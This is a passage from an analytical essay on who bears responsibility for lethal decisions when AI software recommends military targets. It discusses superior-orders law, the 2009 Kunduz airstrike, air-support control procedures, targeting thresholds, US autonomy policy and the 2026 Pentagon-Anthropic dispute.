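The pilot's dependence on that authority has a legal limit, because soldiers must refuse some orders. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, excuses a person who commits a crime under orders only if he had a legal duty to obey the order, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. The United States has not joined the court, but rule 916(d) of its court-martial rules similarly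 makes obedience a defence unless the accused knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known.

The same idea appears in the Hostage Case, a trial of German generals after the Second World War. *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court* quotes a passage in which the judges would protect a subordinate who did not know an order was illegal and could not reasonably have been expected to know.

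Armies have reasons to keep the duty to refuse orders narrow, since a unit that debates each order under fire may not survive. The judges in *Sean Kevin Canning v The Crown* quote a Victorian authority on military law that required "prompt immediate and unhesitating obedience" to orders that were not obviously illegal. According to Hansard's *Orders to soldiers obeyance*, the British government told Parliament in 1954 that a soldier refuses any order at his peril. If a court later finds the order lawful, his belief that it was unlawful is no defence.

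Together, the two rules give a soldier who doubts an order more reason to fire than to refuse. He has a defence if he obeys an order that turns out to be unlawful, unless the illegality was obvious, but none if he refuses an order that turns out to be lawful. Soldiers may fire even when the illegality is obvious. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order, yet US forces fired on the two survivors of the Caribbean boat strike. Officials dispute that the men were protected as shipwrecked, and the public does not know what the people who launched the missile had been told about them.

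An order that rests on a wrong AI recommendation will rarely look illegal. A soldier can tell that an order to shoot prisoners is illegal without knowing anything else. But "Attack the white lorry in the yard" is an ordinary order, and it would be worded the same way if the lorry were carrying irrigation pipes. The pilot needs to know something about the lorry to spot the mistake, and the duty to refuse illegal orders does not entitle him to that information.

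### What counts as a shooter's own grounds

On this view, somebody must tell the pilot that software found the lorry, because he needs his own grounds for believing that it is an enemy vehicle, and the software's output is not enough. If the analyst tells him that the lorry has the same broken tailgate as the one in last night's footage, he can look for the tailgate, whereas a score of 0.87 gives him nothing to look for. He also cannot ask the software what the score was based on, and the software will never have to justify it in court. The pilot should therefore hear what evidence there is apart from the score, and what he might see in the yard that would count against the identification.

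The police rules on critical shots show why the colonel cannot fill this gap by vouching for the software. An officer may fire on his commander's word because the commander has decisive information that she cannot share. A colonel who passes on a score she cannot explain has no such information, so the pilot who trusts her is trusting the software. The College also rejects any "tipping point" at which a shot is automatically authorised, because officers might misread a complicated condition in the moment. A rule that crews may attack any vehicle scoring above 0.9 would be such a tipping point. Police work to a stricter legal standard than soldiers, but the worry about misunderstanding applies to both.

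This view does not rule out machines that help a shooter hit the target he has chosen, such as rifle sights that time the shot. Software may also give a pilot good reason to wait if it reports that the lorry does not match the one in the footage. This holds even if he cannot check the report, because he usually needs stronger grounds to kill than to hold fire. But if he waits, the lorry may leave and its crew may fire on the town again that night.

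A person who has their own grounds for firing can still be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ramos (2026) describes a battle in Afghanistan in August 2009, when he was with a platoon of US Army Rangers. They had been fighting for twenty hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

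The men on the ridge were reporting what they had seen, which is close to what this view requires. But soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is approaching are likely to read movement as the enemy, so the three reports may not have been independent, and their agreement may have been weaker evidence than it seemed. Ramos had authorised the shots and others had fired them, yet he told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. His account counts against the idea that only the shooter decides.

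It does support the demand for human judgement close to the target. Ramos thinks software might have helped him that day by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but he would not let it make the decision in close combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and in his view a pattern-matching machine lacks the understanding of intent and context needed to tell these apart. He is more open to autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them.

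### Crews who cannot see the target

An obvious objection is that many shooters are far from the target, though distance alone is not the problem. The drone crew in the farmyard case watched from safety and had time to wait for the boy to leave, while a rifleman in an ambush has neither advantage. The objection is much stronger for a missile crew given coordinates and a launch time for a building 300 kilometres away, because they will never see the building and cannot learn who is inside, however conscientious they are.

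Supporters can reply that the person who fires does not need to have seen the target to have grounds for firing. The College says an armed officer may rely on intelligence from others, and a missile crew could receive, with the target's coordinates, a page stating what the target is, who identified it and how, when someone last checked it, and what is next door. If outdated intelligence caused the strike on the school in Minab, a crew that knew the date of the last check could at least have asked for a newer one. Where secrecy or lack of time rules out such a page, the crew fires on trust, like the officer who hears "critical shot authorised".

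This reply shows that a distant crew can have some grounds for its decision, but it is doubtful that they are the crew's own, because the page would come from the headquarters that approved the strike. If software both identified the building and wrote the summary, the summary would repeat the colonel's mistake, and the crew's agreement would add nothing to hers. For the crew to check the target independently, the force would have to give it information from another source, such as a recent image that the software had not interpreted. That might be feasible for one missile against a fixed target, but it is hard to see how crews could do it for a thousand targets in a day.

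## The view that one person approves and another may refuse

People who want to divide the decision would require every attack to have the consent of at least two people who know different things, so that a crew doesn't simply repeat its headquarters' mistakes. For example, a colonel may have read the intercepts, while a pilot can see an irrigation pump at the target. The pilot could not attack a target the colonel had rejected. But if he reported the pump and she told him to fire anyway, he could still refuse.

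How much a second consent adds depends on whether the two people make the same errors. Suppose, for illustration, that the colonel and the pilot each overlook one mistaken target in ten. If they use different evidence and their errors are unrelated, only one mistaken target in a hundred gets past both of them. If they rely on the same report and make the same errors, one in ten still gets through, as it would with the colonel's consent alone.

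Letting a second person refuse also blocks more sound attacks. If each person wrongly refuses one sound attack in twenty, the force loses almost one in ten. Supporters accept this because they want stronger grounds for killing than for holding fire.

### Who may stop an air attack

Close air support, in which aircraft attack enemies near friendly troops, already works roughly like this. The main US manual on it is *Joint Publication 3-09.3*. The ground commander approves the target, since he knows where his troops are and what they need. A US Marine Corps student handout gives this responsibility to the lowest-level ground commander unless a higher commander has kept it.

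A joint terminal attack controller, a specialist trained to direct aircraft, gives an aircrew the target and clears them to release a weapon with the words "cleared hot". The controller can withhold clearance if, for example, the aircraft is lining up on the wrong building. The crew must then find the target and decide whether to release, because clearance permits a release but does not require it. According to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, any participant can also stop an attack by saying "abort" three times over the radio.

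Crews do refuse requests to fire. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Holding Fire Over Afghanistan* describes an F-16 pilot, Captain Roberto Flammia, who saw several men with backpacks running along a streambed towards a US position at night. A controller asked him to strafe them, and he refused because he saw no reason to.

How much each person can check depends on which of three types of control the controller uses. In all three, the controller keeps the power to abort.

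| Type of control | What the controller sees | What the controller clears | What the crew chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Both the aircraft and the target | Each attack separately | Whether to release |
| Type 2 | Perhaps neither, but has current information about the target | Each attack separately | Whether to release |
| Type 3 | Perhaps neither | Several attacks within limits of place, time or kind of target | Which targets to attack within those limits, and when |

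Under Type 1, the controller and the crew look at the same target from different places. Under Type 2, the controller may be watching video from the aircraft he is directing, in which case his view is not a separate check on the crew's. Type 3 is the fastest, and it gives the crew much of the right to approve targets. During the month of major combat in Iraq in 2003, aircraft struck 15,592 aim points on missions that combined close air support with attacks in assigned areas. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Armed Overwatch* reports that much of this was Type 3. Armed forces seem to save time by giving up separate consents when the number of targets rises.

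Some requirements for a second person's consent are worth dropping. In *Putting the Enemy Back in CAS*, Brady, an Air Force major, describes a strike on a convoy in the campaign against Islamic State. The crew had found the convoy themselves, and the nearest friendly troops were 40 kilometres away, but controllers hundreds of kilometres away still directed the attack by satellite radio. Brady considers this a misuse of procedures that exist to protect nearby troops. He is right if the controllers knew nothing that the crew did not. If they had reports about who was in the convoy, requiring their consent could have protected the passengers.

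### Article 57 and the British statement

The law of war also has separate rules for preparing an attack and for stopping one, both in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. Paragraph 2(a) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target and limit civilian harm. Paragraph 2(b) requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended once it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful. Because paragraph 2(b) does not name anyone, supporters of divided authority can read it as covering everyone able to stop the attack, including the pilot.

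The United Kingdom accepted a narrower duty when it ratified the Protocol in 1998. One of its statements, which appears in the UK Government's *The Geneva Conventions Act (First Protocol) Order 1998* (1998), limits paragraph 2(b) to those with "the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack". This is sensible for most weapons, because a clerk who hears about a strike has no authority to stop it, and a crew whose bomb is already falling may have no means of diverting it.

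Software makes "practical possibility" harder to interpret. Suppose that at 09:43, two minutes before the pilot fires, the brigade's software receives an image of last night's lorry parked thirty kilometres away. The software cuts the score for the lorry in the farmyard from 0.87 to 0.31, but the pilot's screen still shows only the colonel's clearance. He has the authority to hold fire and can do so by leaving the trigger alone, but he knows of no reason to.

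If "practical possibility" means the physical ability to stop, the pilot has a duty under paragraph 2(b), but nothing has become apparent to him that would require him to act. If it also means having access to the reason for stopping, he has no duty. He breaks no rule on either reading, even though the missile hits the wrong lorry. A force could therefore reduce its crews' duties by showing them less information.

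Other British statements partly answer this. In them, Britain defines "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, and expects people who plan, decide upon or execute attacks to assess information from all sources "reasonably available" to them. A score on the force's own server seems reasonably available to the headquarters, if not to the pilot. The people who decided what his screen would show may therefore have failed to do everything feasible under paragraph 2(a). But this puts the duty back on the planners and leaves the pilot's right to refuse as useless as before.

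### The tanker strike at Kunduz

On 3 September 2009, insurgents in northern Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers and killed one of the drivers. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometres from a German base, and the insurgents had villagers siphon off the fuel. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) describes what happened next. The base commander, Colonel Georg Klein, gave his own account to a parliamentary inquiry, recorded in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll* (2010).

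Klein had reasons to fear the tankers. An ambush that day had wounded three of his soldiers, and two of his companies were hours away in the north. He had warnings of attacks on his base, and nine days earlier a bomb in a tanker had killed 39 people in Kandahar. Shortly after midnight, a US B-1 bomber found the hijacked tankers and sent video to a command post at the base. Klein's controller, a staff sergeant, counted about seventy people around the tankers and told him that the bomber's crew had seen rifles and rocket launchers.

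Klein relied on one Afghan informant to identify those people, and never spoke to him. A captain questioned the informant through an interpreter in another room and came back at least seven times, each time reporting that only insurgents were present. Klein believed the informant could see the sandbank because his descriptions matched the video almost exactly. The geographer Derek Gregory, in Geographical Imaginations' *Kunduz and ‘seeing like a military’*, writes that the informant was telephoning contacts at the scene and had the lowest reliability grade on which forces could act. Even if the informant had been an eyewitness, the match with the video could confirm only his account of where the vehicles were and how people moved around them, not whether those people were villagers.

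Klein also reasoned that ordinary people would be at home because it was the middle of the night in Ramadan. Abdul Hanan, a villager who lost two sons in the strike, later argued that many civilians had been out that night because it was Ramadan.

Klein twice declined to let the B-1 bomb the tankers. When it left to refuel, the headquarters of the NATO-led force told his controller that replacement aircraft were available only for "troops in contact", meaning troops fighting the enemy. At about 01:00 Klein declared troops in contact, although none of his troops were near the river. He testified that the rules allowed this when a threat was imminent, and that he had needed the aircraft to see what was happening.

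Two American F-15s arrived at about 01:10. Gregory reconstructs the crews' conversations from a redacted cockpit transcript. The jets' infrared sensors showed people as black spots. "I'm not seeing any imminent threat," one airman said. The crews asked the controller to confirm that everyone below was hostile, and he replied that they were, according to intelligence. They asked whether he wanted to hit the vehicles or the people, and he said the people. At least three times they offered to fly low over the sandbank to scatter the crowd before bombing the tankers. The controller refused and told them to stay high and hidden.

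The crews wondered whether they needed clearance from a higher headquarters and considered calling the US air operations centre in Qatar. "Something doesn't feel right," one of them said. While they were discussing it, the controller told them the commander was next to him and had approved the attack. They asked one last time whether the threat was imminent. The controller said it was, because the insurgents would take the fuel, regroup and probably attack the base. The crews released two 500-pound bombs at 01:49.

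Hanan's sons, Abdul Bayan and Nesarullah, were twelve and eight. Nobody has established how many others died. An Afghan government commission counted 69 insurgents and 30 civilians dead, while the United Nations mission counted 74 dead civilians. Germany paid $5,000 each to the families of 91 dead and to 11 injured people, without admitting liability.

### Who could have refused at Kunduz

Klein could have waited, the controller could have declined to pass on the clearance, and the crews could have refused to drop their bombs. The crews had the strongest doubts, but they couldn't test the most important claim, the informant's account of whether villagers were present. They knew about the informant only what the controller told them, and Klein was watching video from their own aircraft. Their consent therefore depended on the same evidence about villagers as Klein's.

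The crews did know something about the threat, since they could see no German troops near the tankers and the base looked far away. A low pass was also a sensible option without knowing who the people were, because villagers who ran from the jet would have survived whether or not Klein was right about them. The pass might not have scared everyone away. A tanker driver told Der Spiegel that armed men had shouted at people to leave because bombs were coming, and that nobody wanted to miss the free fuel. But a low-flying jet is a stronger warning than a shout.

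Klein may not have known how worried the crews were. He testified that he could not follow the radio traffic because the controller used many abbreviations and had a strong American accent, and that only the controller was allowed to talk to the pilots. He remembered hearing of one offer of a low pass, at about 01:40, which he turned down because he thought the people on the sandbank had heard aircraft for two hours and were ignoring them. If his memory is right, he approved the strike without properly hearing the doubts of the crews, who could refuse to carry it out.

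Higher headquarters might also have refused, but nobody asked them to approve the strike. According to Gregory, the strike would have needed clearance from Kabul if no troops were in imminent danger, and from a NATO command above Kabul if civilians were at risk. Klein believed that his troops were in danger and that no civilians were present, so he needed neither clearance. He told the inquiry that he had not consulted his general because nobody could have had a better picture of the situation than he did. Any system of divided consent has this weakness, since the first person's judgement of the facts can determine whether anyone else checks it.

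### What the courts decided

Germany's Federal Prosecutor General opened a criminal investigation of Klein and his controller in March 2010 and closed it five weeks later. He classed the fighting as a non-international armed conflict, to which Article 57 does not apply as a treaty rule, though customary law imposes similar duties. Klein could be guilty of the war crime only if he had been certain that he would cause disproportionate civilian harm, and the prosecutor believed his statement that he had expected none. The strike met the elements of murder under the ordinary criminal code, but the prosecutor held that it was lawful under the law of war, which gave Klein a defence.

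He gave the crews' doubts little weight. Insurgents and villagers dressed alike, so in his view the pilots could not have helped establish whether civilians were present. He also considered any breach of the rules of engagement irrelevant to whether the strike was lawful, because those rules protected civilians more than the law required. He noted that Klein had chosen smaller bombs than the pilots recommended, so in that respect the colonel was more cautious than they were.

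Hanan tried to force a prosecution. The Düsseldorf Court of Appeal rejected his motion in 2011 because it did not meet the formal requirements. The Federal Constitutional Court refused to take up his complaint in 2015, holding that the investigation had been adequate. In a separate compensation case, the Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that Klein had not culpably breached the law of war. It accepted the lower courts' finding that he could not have foreseen the presence of civilians and had taken all feasible precautions.

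Other inquiries were harsher. According to Der Spiegel, whose report Gregory quotes, a board set up by the NATO-led force found that one informant and the aerial video were not enough to judge such a complex scene. It also found that the intelligence had identified no specific threat to the base that night. The Bundestag's inquiry concluded in 2011 that Klein had broken some of the rules of engagement and should not have ordered the strike, though it found his decision understandable.

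On 16 February 2021, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on Hanan's complaint that Germany had failed to investigate the airstrike properly. The judges held unanimously that Germany had not violated the right to life in this respect. Verfassungsblog (2021), a forum for legal commentary, points out that the case was not about the legality of the airstrike itself. ECCHR, a human rights organisation in Berlin, accuses Germany's government and armed forces of having repeatedly given their own interests priority over criminal prosecutions.

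The criminal case against Klein depended on what he had expected, so doubts that never reached him could not count against him. That is fair to Klein, but it gives a force little legal incentive to make sure its commanders hear their pilots' doubts.

### When each person relies on the other

Critics of divided authority say that it makes everyone less careful. An approver who knows that a pilot will look again may check less thoroughly, and the pilot may assume that the approver has already checked. In the earlier invented example, one careful person working alone misses 10% of mistaken targets. If two people relax until each misses 40%, then 16% get past both even if their errors are unrelated, which is worse than one careful person would do.

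Kunduz fits this criticism in part. The crews deferred to a controller who said he had intelligence, and one crew member accepted that he might know more than they did. The controller relied on the approval of the commander, Klein, who left the technical details to the controller and assumed that the pilots understood what sort of threat he had declared. But Klein asked for repeated confirmation, the informant's handler kept calling, and the crews kept raising objections. They relied on one another mainly because nobody could check the whole case, which is harder to fix than laziness. The same problem recurred in the city in 2015, when a gunship crew doubted that a building was their target but fired after a ground team that could not see it told them to, as *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016) recounts.

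A better division would give each person a separate question. The colonel would establish whose lorry it is and the pilot would establish who is in the yard, so neither could assume that the other had done their part. Each would be fully responsible for their own answer, so dividing the decision need not divide the blame. The aircrew's responsibility is easily overlooked. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, the Social Democrats' group in the German parliament, for example, concluded that Klein alone was responsible for the decision to use weapons, although the bombs could not have fallen without the crews' consent.

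It is harder to have each person answer a separate question when the same software informs them all. If it identifies the lorry to the colonel as the rocket team's and outlines the two men on the pilot's screen as fighters, the colonel and the pilot may both be repeating the same software error. A rule requiring two people to consent to an AI recommendation would not remove that risk.

Even a pilot with independent information would need time to use it. *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), a policy paper on autonomous weapons, reports broad agreement that human control should mean more than a chance to abort at the last moment. The F-15 crews had about forty minutes over the river and asked good questions, which the controller answered with assurances. They dropped the bombs before an aircraft with better cameras, already on its way, could reach the sandbank.

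## The view that the decision is made when the system and its rules are approved

On this view, the people who test weapons and write the rules for them make most of the decision to kill. They can take months, while the F-15 crews at Kunduz had about forty minutes to question the attack. Before the white lorry drove into the farmyard, officials had accepted the software that marked it, and someone had set the score at which a vehicle goes on the list. The government had approved the rules of engagement, and the colonel's superiors had settled which strikes she could approve, so at 09:34 she was applying their choices to one lorry.

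This view is most convincing for defensive weapons. A missile flying at 700 metres a second covers twenty kilometres in under half a minute, and a warship may face several at once, so no captain could approve each shot. She decides to use force when she switches the ship's guns to automatic, after checking that no friendly aircraft is near and restricting the guns to fast objects heading for the ship. If she forgets that a friendly jet is due to fly over, she has made the mistake before the jet comes into range.

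### Thresholds, areas and times

Choosing a confidence threshold, the score at which software puts a vehicle on the list, looks like a technical task. It is also a choice about how many mistaken targets to accept. Suppose testers run the farmyard software on 1,000 vehicles, 50 of which carry rockets, and get these invented results:

| Threshold | Rocket carriers listed (of 50) | Other vehicles listed (of 950) | Share of the list that is wrong |
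|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45 | 19 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 35 | 4 | 10% |

An official who sets the threshold at 0.9 keeps fifteen harmless vehicles off the list but misses ten more rocket carriers, some of which may fire on the town. His choice applies to every vehicle the software will examine. The lorry in the farmyard scored 0.87, so it reaches the analyst under the lower threshold but not at 0.9. She can still propose a vehicle that the software left out, but with forty others waiting she has little reason to look for one.

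The commander's choice of area and time can matter as much as the threshold. If she uses the software at 0.8 in a district where only 5 vehicles in 1,000 carry rockets, it will list four or five rocket carriers and about twenty other vehicles, so roughly four-fifths of the list will be wrong even though the software hasn't changed. She could improve the list by searching only the roads near a launch site in the hours after a launch, when a larger share of the vehicles there will be rocket carriers.

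This view depends on the battlefield resembling the test conditions. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt (2023) describes a sensor that reports 95% confidence that an enemy truck is ahead. That number measures how well the sensor's data fit its model of a truck. An enemy could produce the same score with cardboard cut-outs of wheels, and in fog the software might classify every vehicle as a truck.

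### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US policy on weapons largely follows this view. In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require anyone to approve each engagement or, as Just Security points out, to keep constant control of the weapon. A commander who understands a weapon and limits where, when and against what it may operate can meet the standard without seeing a target.

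The United States deliberately left the standard flexible. In a 2016 statement that Just Security cites, its mission to the United Nations explained that the right level of judgement depends on the setting. If a person had to approve every shot, the warship's guns would be useless against a salvo of missiles, but a rule loose enough for those guns would also let a drone hunt for lorries among farmhouses.

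America's allies have chosen similar wording. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, British forces work under "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". It is hard to show that anyone has broken such a standard. If the colonel approves forty recommendations in an hour, her superiors can call that appropriate to a fast-moving battle even if her critics say she used too little judgement. A Senate committee's defence bill would put the same phrase into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but doing so would not by itself settle that argument.

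The directive is more specific about what must happen before anyone uses a weapon. Testers must try it under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt to it. They must have good reason to expect it to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, to break off or ask an operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions on and off.

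Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve at both stages. The under secretary for research must also approve before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures requires a new review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or drones against objects such as incoming missiles.

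On this view, those officials come closer than the operator who launches an autonomous weapon to deciding whom it kills. But the directive does not cover the software that found the lorry, so none of them had to approve it.

The evidence on how carefully officials do this early work is not reassuring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials who were each building an AI weapon or tool for the Pentagon. NPR reported the results in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which good testing should reveal. But four said their project's requirements did not match the department's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that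 helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts.

Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, some of them were at an early stage, and the principles come from a memo that officials do not treat as binding. The answers about monitoring still matter a good deal for this view, because approving a system once and then relying on it is reasonable only if somebody will notice when battlefield conditions stop resembling those in the test.

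### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes that a commander make this early decision in an "advance control directive", which would state what an autonomous system may do during a period when nobody can intervene. She models it on the advance care directive, in which a patient states which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to speak for themselves. She proposes deciding in advance because people cannot deliberate at the speed of a cyberattack or stay alert through weeks of an underwater drone's uneventful patrol.

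The commander would prepare by working through possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would slow down fast events and speed up slow ones until a person could follow them. The resulting directive would describe the system, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out and the legal limits on them. It would also record the commander's goals, how much risk she accepts and who is responsible for which functions. In the field, the system would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and keep a log, which investigators could later check against what she had authorised.

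For a drone that hunts rocket carriers, such a directive might permit an attack on any lorry carrying launch tubes within five kilometres of a launch site and twelve hours of a launch, if no bystanders are within a hundred metres. That is more precise than most orders to a human crew. Devitt expects this precision because a human subordinate can interpret a loose order sensibly and a machine may not.

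She argues only that a justified weapon ought to have a directive like this, not that any particular weapon is acceptable. She also borrows a condition from medical law, where a patient's directive loses force if her doctors misled her or told her too little. Similarly, a commander would not be morally responsible for what she signed if officials had given her only part of the facts. If the testers left the fog trials out of their report, the commander's signature on the drone's directive is weak evidence that she would have accepted its behaviour in fog.

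Devitt acknowledges that the medical model has worked badly. She cites extensive evidence that advance care directives often make no difference to the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and no prior conversation can cover every combination of illness and treatment. She replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that the machine will not depart from the agreement. This is a fair answer for one of her examples, a robot searching a collapsed mine for survivors, but it helps less with the drone. Patients' directives fail largely because circumstances arise that nobody described in advance, and a machine that follows its instructions faithfully will follow them in those circumstances too.

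### The changes of 2026

If judgement happens mostly in advance, then changes to testing and doctrine affect who gets killed. The Pentagon began several such changes in 2026. A departmental AI memo in January apparently removed a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). But Directive 3000.09 remained in place.

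In his June memorandum, President Trump ordered an update to the directive, due by 3 September, and the White House asked for a review every year after that. No new version appears to have come out by early December. Trump also told agencies in the memorandum to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but to test AI systems rigorously and ensure that people can monitor them and correct what they do.

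A week after Trump signed it, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to ask Hegseth how the department would limit the risks of a hurried update if it fielded weapons faster, compressed their testing or curtailed the judgement of commanders and operators. Hegseth had argued in January that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He may be right that delay also leads to deaths. But people who think the decision is made in advance have particular reason to share Gallego's worry, because on their view shorter testing means less human judgement goes into every later attack.

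The new edition of the joint targeting doctrine, the guidance that all the US services share, may go further. The Pentagon did not announce it, but Bloomberg reported on it on 25 June. Two second-hand accounts of that report differ on how much has changed. Amoussou mentions only a larger role for AI in designating targets. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a technology company's blog post, says commanders no longer approve each engagement in advance. In its account, they instead supervise the machine's recommendations, watch for civilians and have perhaps a few seconds to veto an attack. This stronger account needs caution because the Pentagon has not released the text.

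If that account is right, replacing the colonel's approval with a veto is a larger change than it sounds. When an attack needs her approval, nothing happens to the lorry while she takes a phone call at 09:33, but when she has only a veto, the attack goes ahead during the call. The officials who made her silence count as consent would then have decided more about the lorry than she did. Even requiring her approval may achieve little at such speed. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

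Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. He announced it on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin initial operations. Creating it requires an act of Congress, though the memo's two signatories write that Hegseth could delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act. They define its mission as building and sustaining affordable unmanned systems at scale, which leaves open who would authorise attacks. On this view, the command could still have a large part in decisions to kill if its staff choose which systems to field and how to test them.

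### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A company that supplies an AI model may also want a say in the rules for using it. In February 2026 this led to a public quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. According to Human Rights Watch, the company refused to let the Pentagon use its products for mass surveillance of US citizens or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth called its chief executive an "ideological lunatic", according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ.

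In the company's favour, a developer knows a good deal about how its model fails, and contractors are normally free to turn down work they consider unsafe. If the decision to kill is made when officials accept a system, a refusal at that stage may also be the last anyone makes. The government's case rests on democratic control. The White House memorandum describes a chain of accountability that runs from voters through civilian and military leaders to the troops, and company executives are not part of it. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. It also directs them to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to waivers of up to a year.

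The government's argument is strongest against a supplier that could switch off a system during an operation, because that supplier could stop an attack while knowing nothing about the lorry, the yard or the town under fire. The argument is weaker against a company that states its limits before signing, because the government can then buy from someone else, and the memorandum calls for several suppliers. The immediate military stakes may also have been smaller than they seemed. According to Just Security's reading of the directive in July, the US military was not authorising any fully autonomous offensive weapon. The two sides disagreed about whether a supplier may hold the government to such a limit.

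The dispute went to court, and an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the case as a battle over who will control military AI. A ruling on how the government treated one contractor would not necessarily settle who controls military AI supplied by other contractors.

### What rules written in advance miss

The drone's advance control directive would have dealt well with the boy on the bicycle, because the people who wrote it anticipated bystanders. In the case of the irrigation pipes, however, the drone would have killed two farmers, because their lorry met every condition in the directive: it was carrying long tubes near a launch site, a few hours after a launch, with no bystanders nearby.

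Just Security describes a case that is harder to resolve under the Pentagon's own rules. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. The commander approved an attack on the tanks as a group, and she may never have considered what should happen if they scattered.

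The department's officials know that such things happen. An earlier version of the directive, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, listed "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure. The current version partly addresses this by requiring a weapon to break off or consult an operator if it cannot keep to its commander's limits. That works when the weapon can measure the departure, such as leaving its area or running out of time. It does not help the farmers, because the drone has kept to every limit and has detected nothing wrong.

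Supporters can reply that people on the spot also make mistakes. Colonel Klein had live video, an informant and time to think, and he still ordered an attack that killed civilians. A rule that experts wrote calmly and tested on thousands of cases might lead to fewer innocent deaths than leaving each case to tired officers. That is probably true for some weapons, but showing that an arrangement works better does not show whether the people who wrote the rule decided to kill these two men.

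There is some reason to doubt that they did. A minister who raises a speed limit expects more people to die on the roads, but few would say she decided to kill the cyclist whom a driver hits the next year. She accepted a risk to people in general, and the driver made the choices that led to this death. Similarly, the official who set the threshold at 0.8 accepted that some listed vehicles would be harmless, but did not choose the farmers' lorry.

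The comparison fails for an autonomous drone because no one has the driver's role. After the commander launches it, no one makes another choice before it fires its missile, so it is hard to name anyone but the commander who decided. In the original farmyard case, the colonel does have that role. She could have refused to strike the lorry whatever the threshold was, so it is hard to say that the officials had already decided for her. It would be easier to say if nothing on her screen could have given her a reason to refuse.

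## The view that an approver who cannot check a recommendation does not decide

Suppose the colonel's screen shows the lorry marked on a map and the score of 0.87. An analyst has passed the entry on without comparing it with last night's footage, because thirty-nine other entries are waiting. The colonel approves the strike. If the lorry had been carrying irrigation pipes, she would have seen the same map and score and still approved the strike. People who hold this view say she did not decide whether to kill these two men, because no fact about them could have changed her answer.

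People who hold this view reject the commander's view that a person with authority decides whenever she approves, however little she knows. They can agree that officials sometimes decide in advance, but only when, as in this case, nobody who acts after them can tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

### The critics' case

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) begins its case about software that only recommends targets with the law of attack. That law assumes that whoever applies its rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution has the training, information, time and procedures to do so. If the software has misidentified the lorry, the colonel is judging the attack from a picture of the farmyard that she cannot check. She could weigh the danger to bystanders carefully and still approve a strike that kills two farmers.

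An approver may be unable to check a recommendation because the model produces no record of its workings that a person can read, or because nobody has told her what data it used. The details may be classified or a company's trade secret, or the force may never have written them down. AI causes only part of this problem, since a force could fix the secrecy and the missing paperwork with better contracts and manuals.

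Human Rights Watch cites Gaza, where the Israeli military reportedly used a system called Lavender to flag tens of thousands of people as suspected members of armed groups. One officer, +972 Magazine reported, said he added nothing beyond a rubber stamp. Human Rights Watch wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on any AI system until they can ensure, among other things, that people actually make life-and-death decisions and are not just formally involved.

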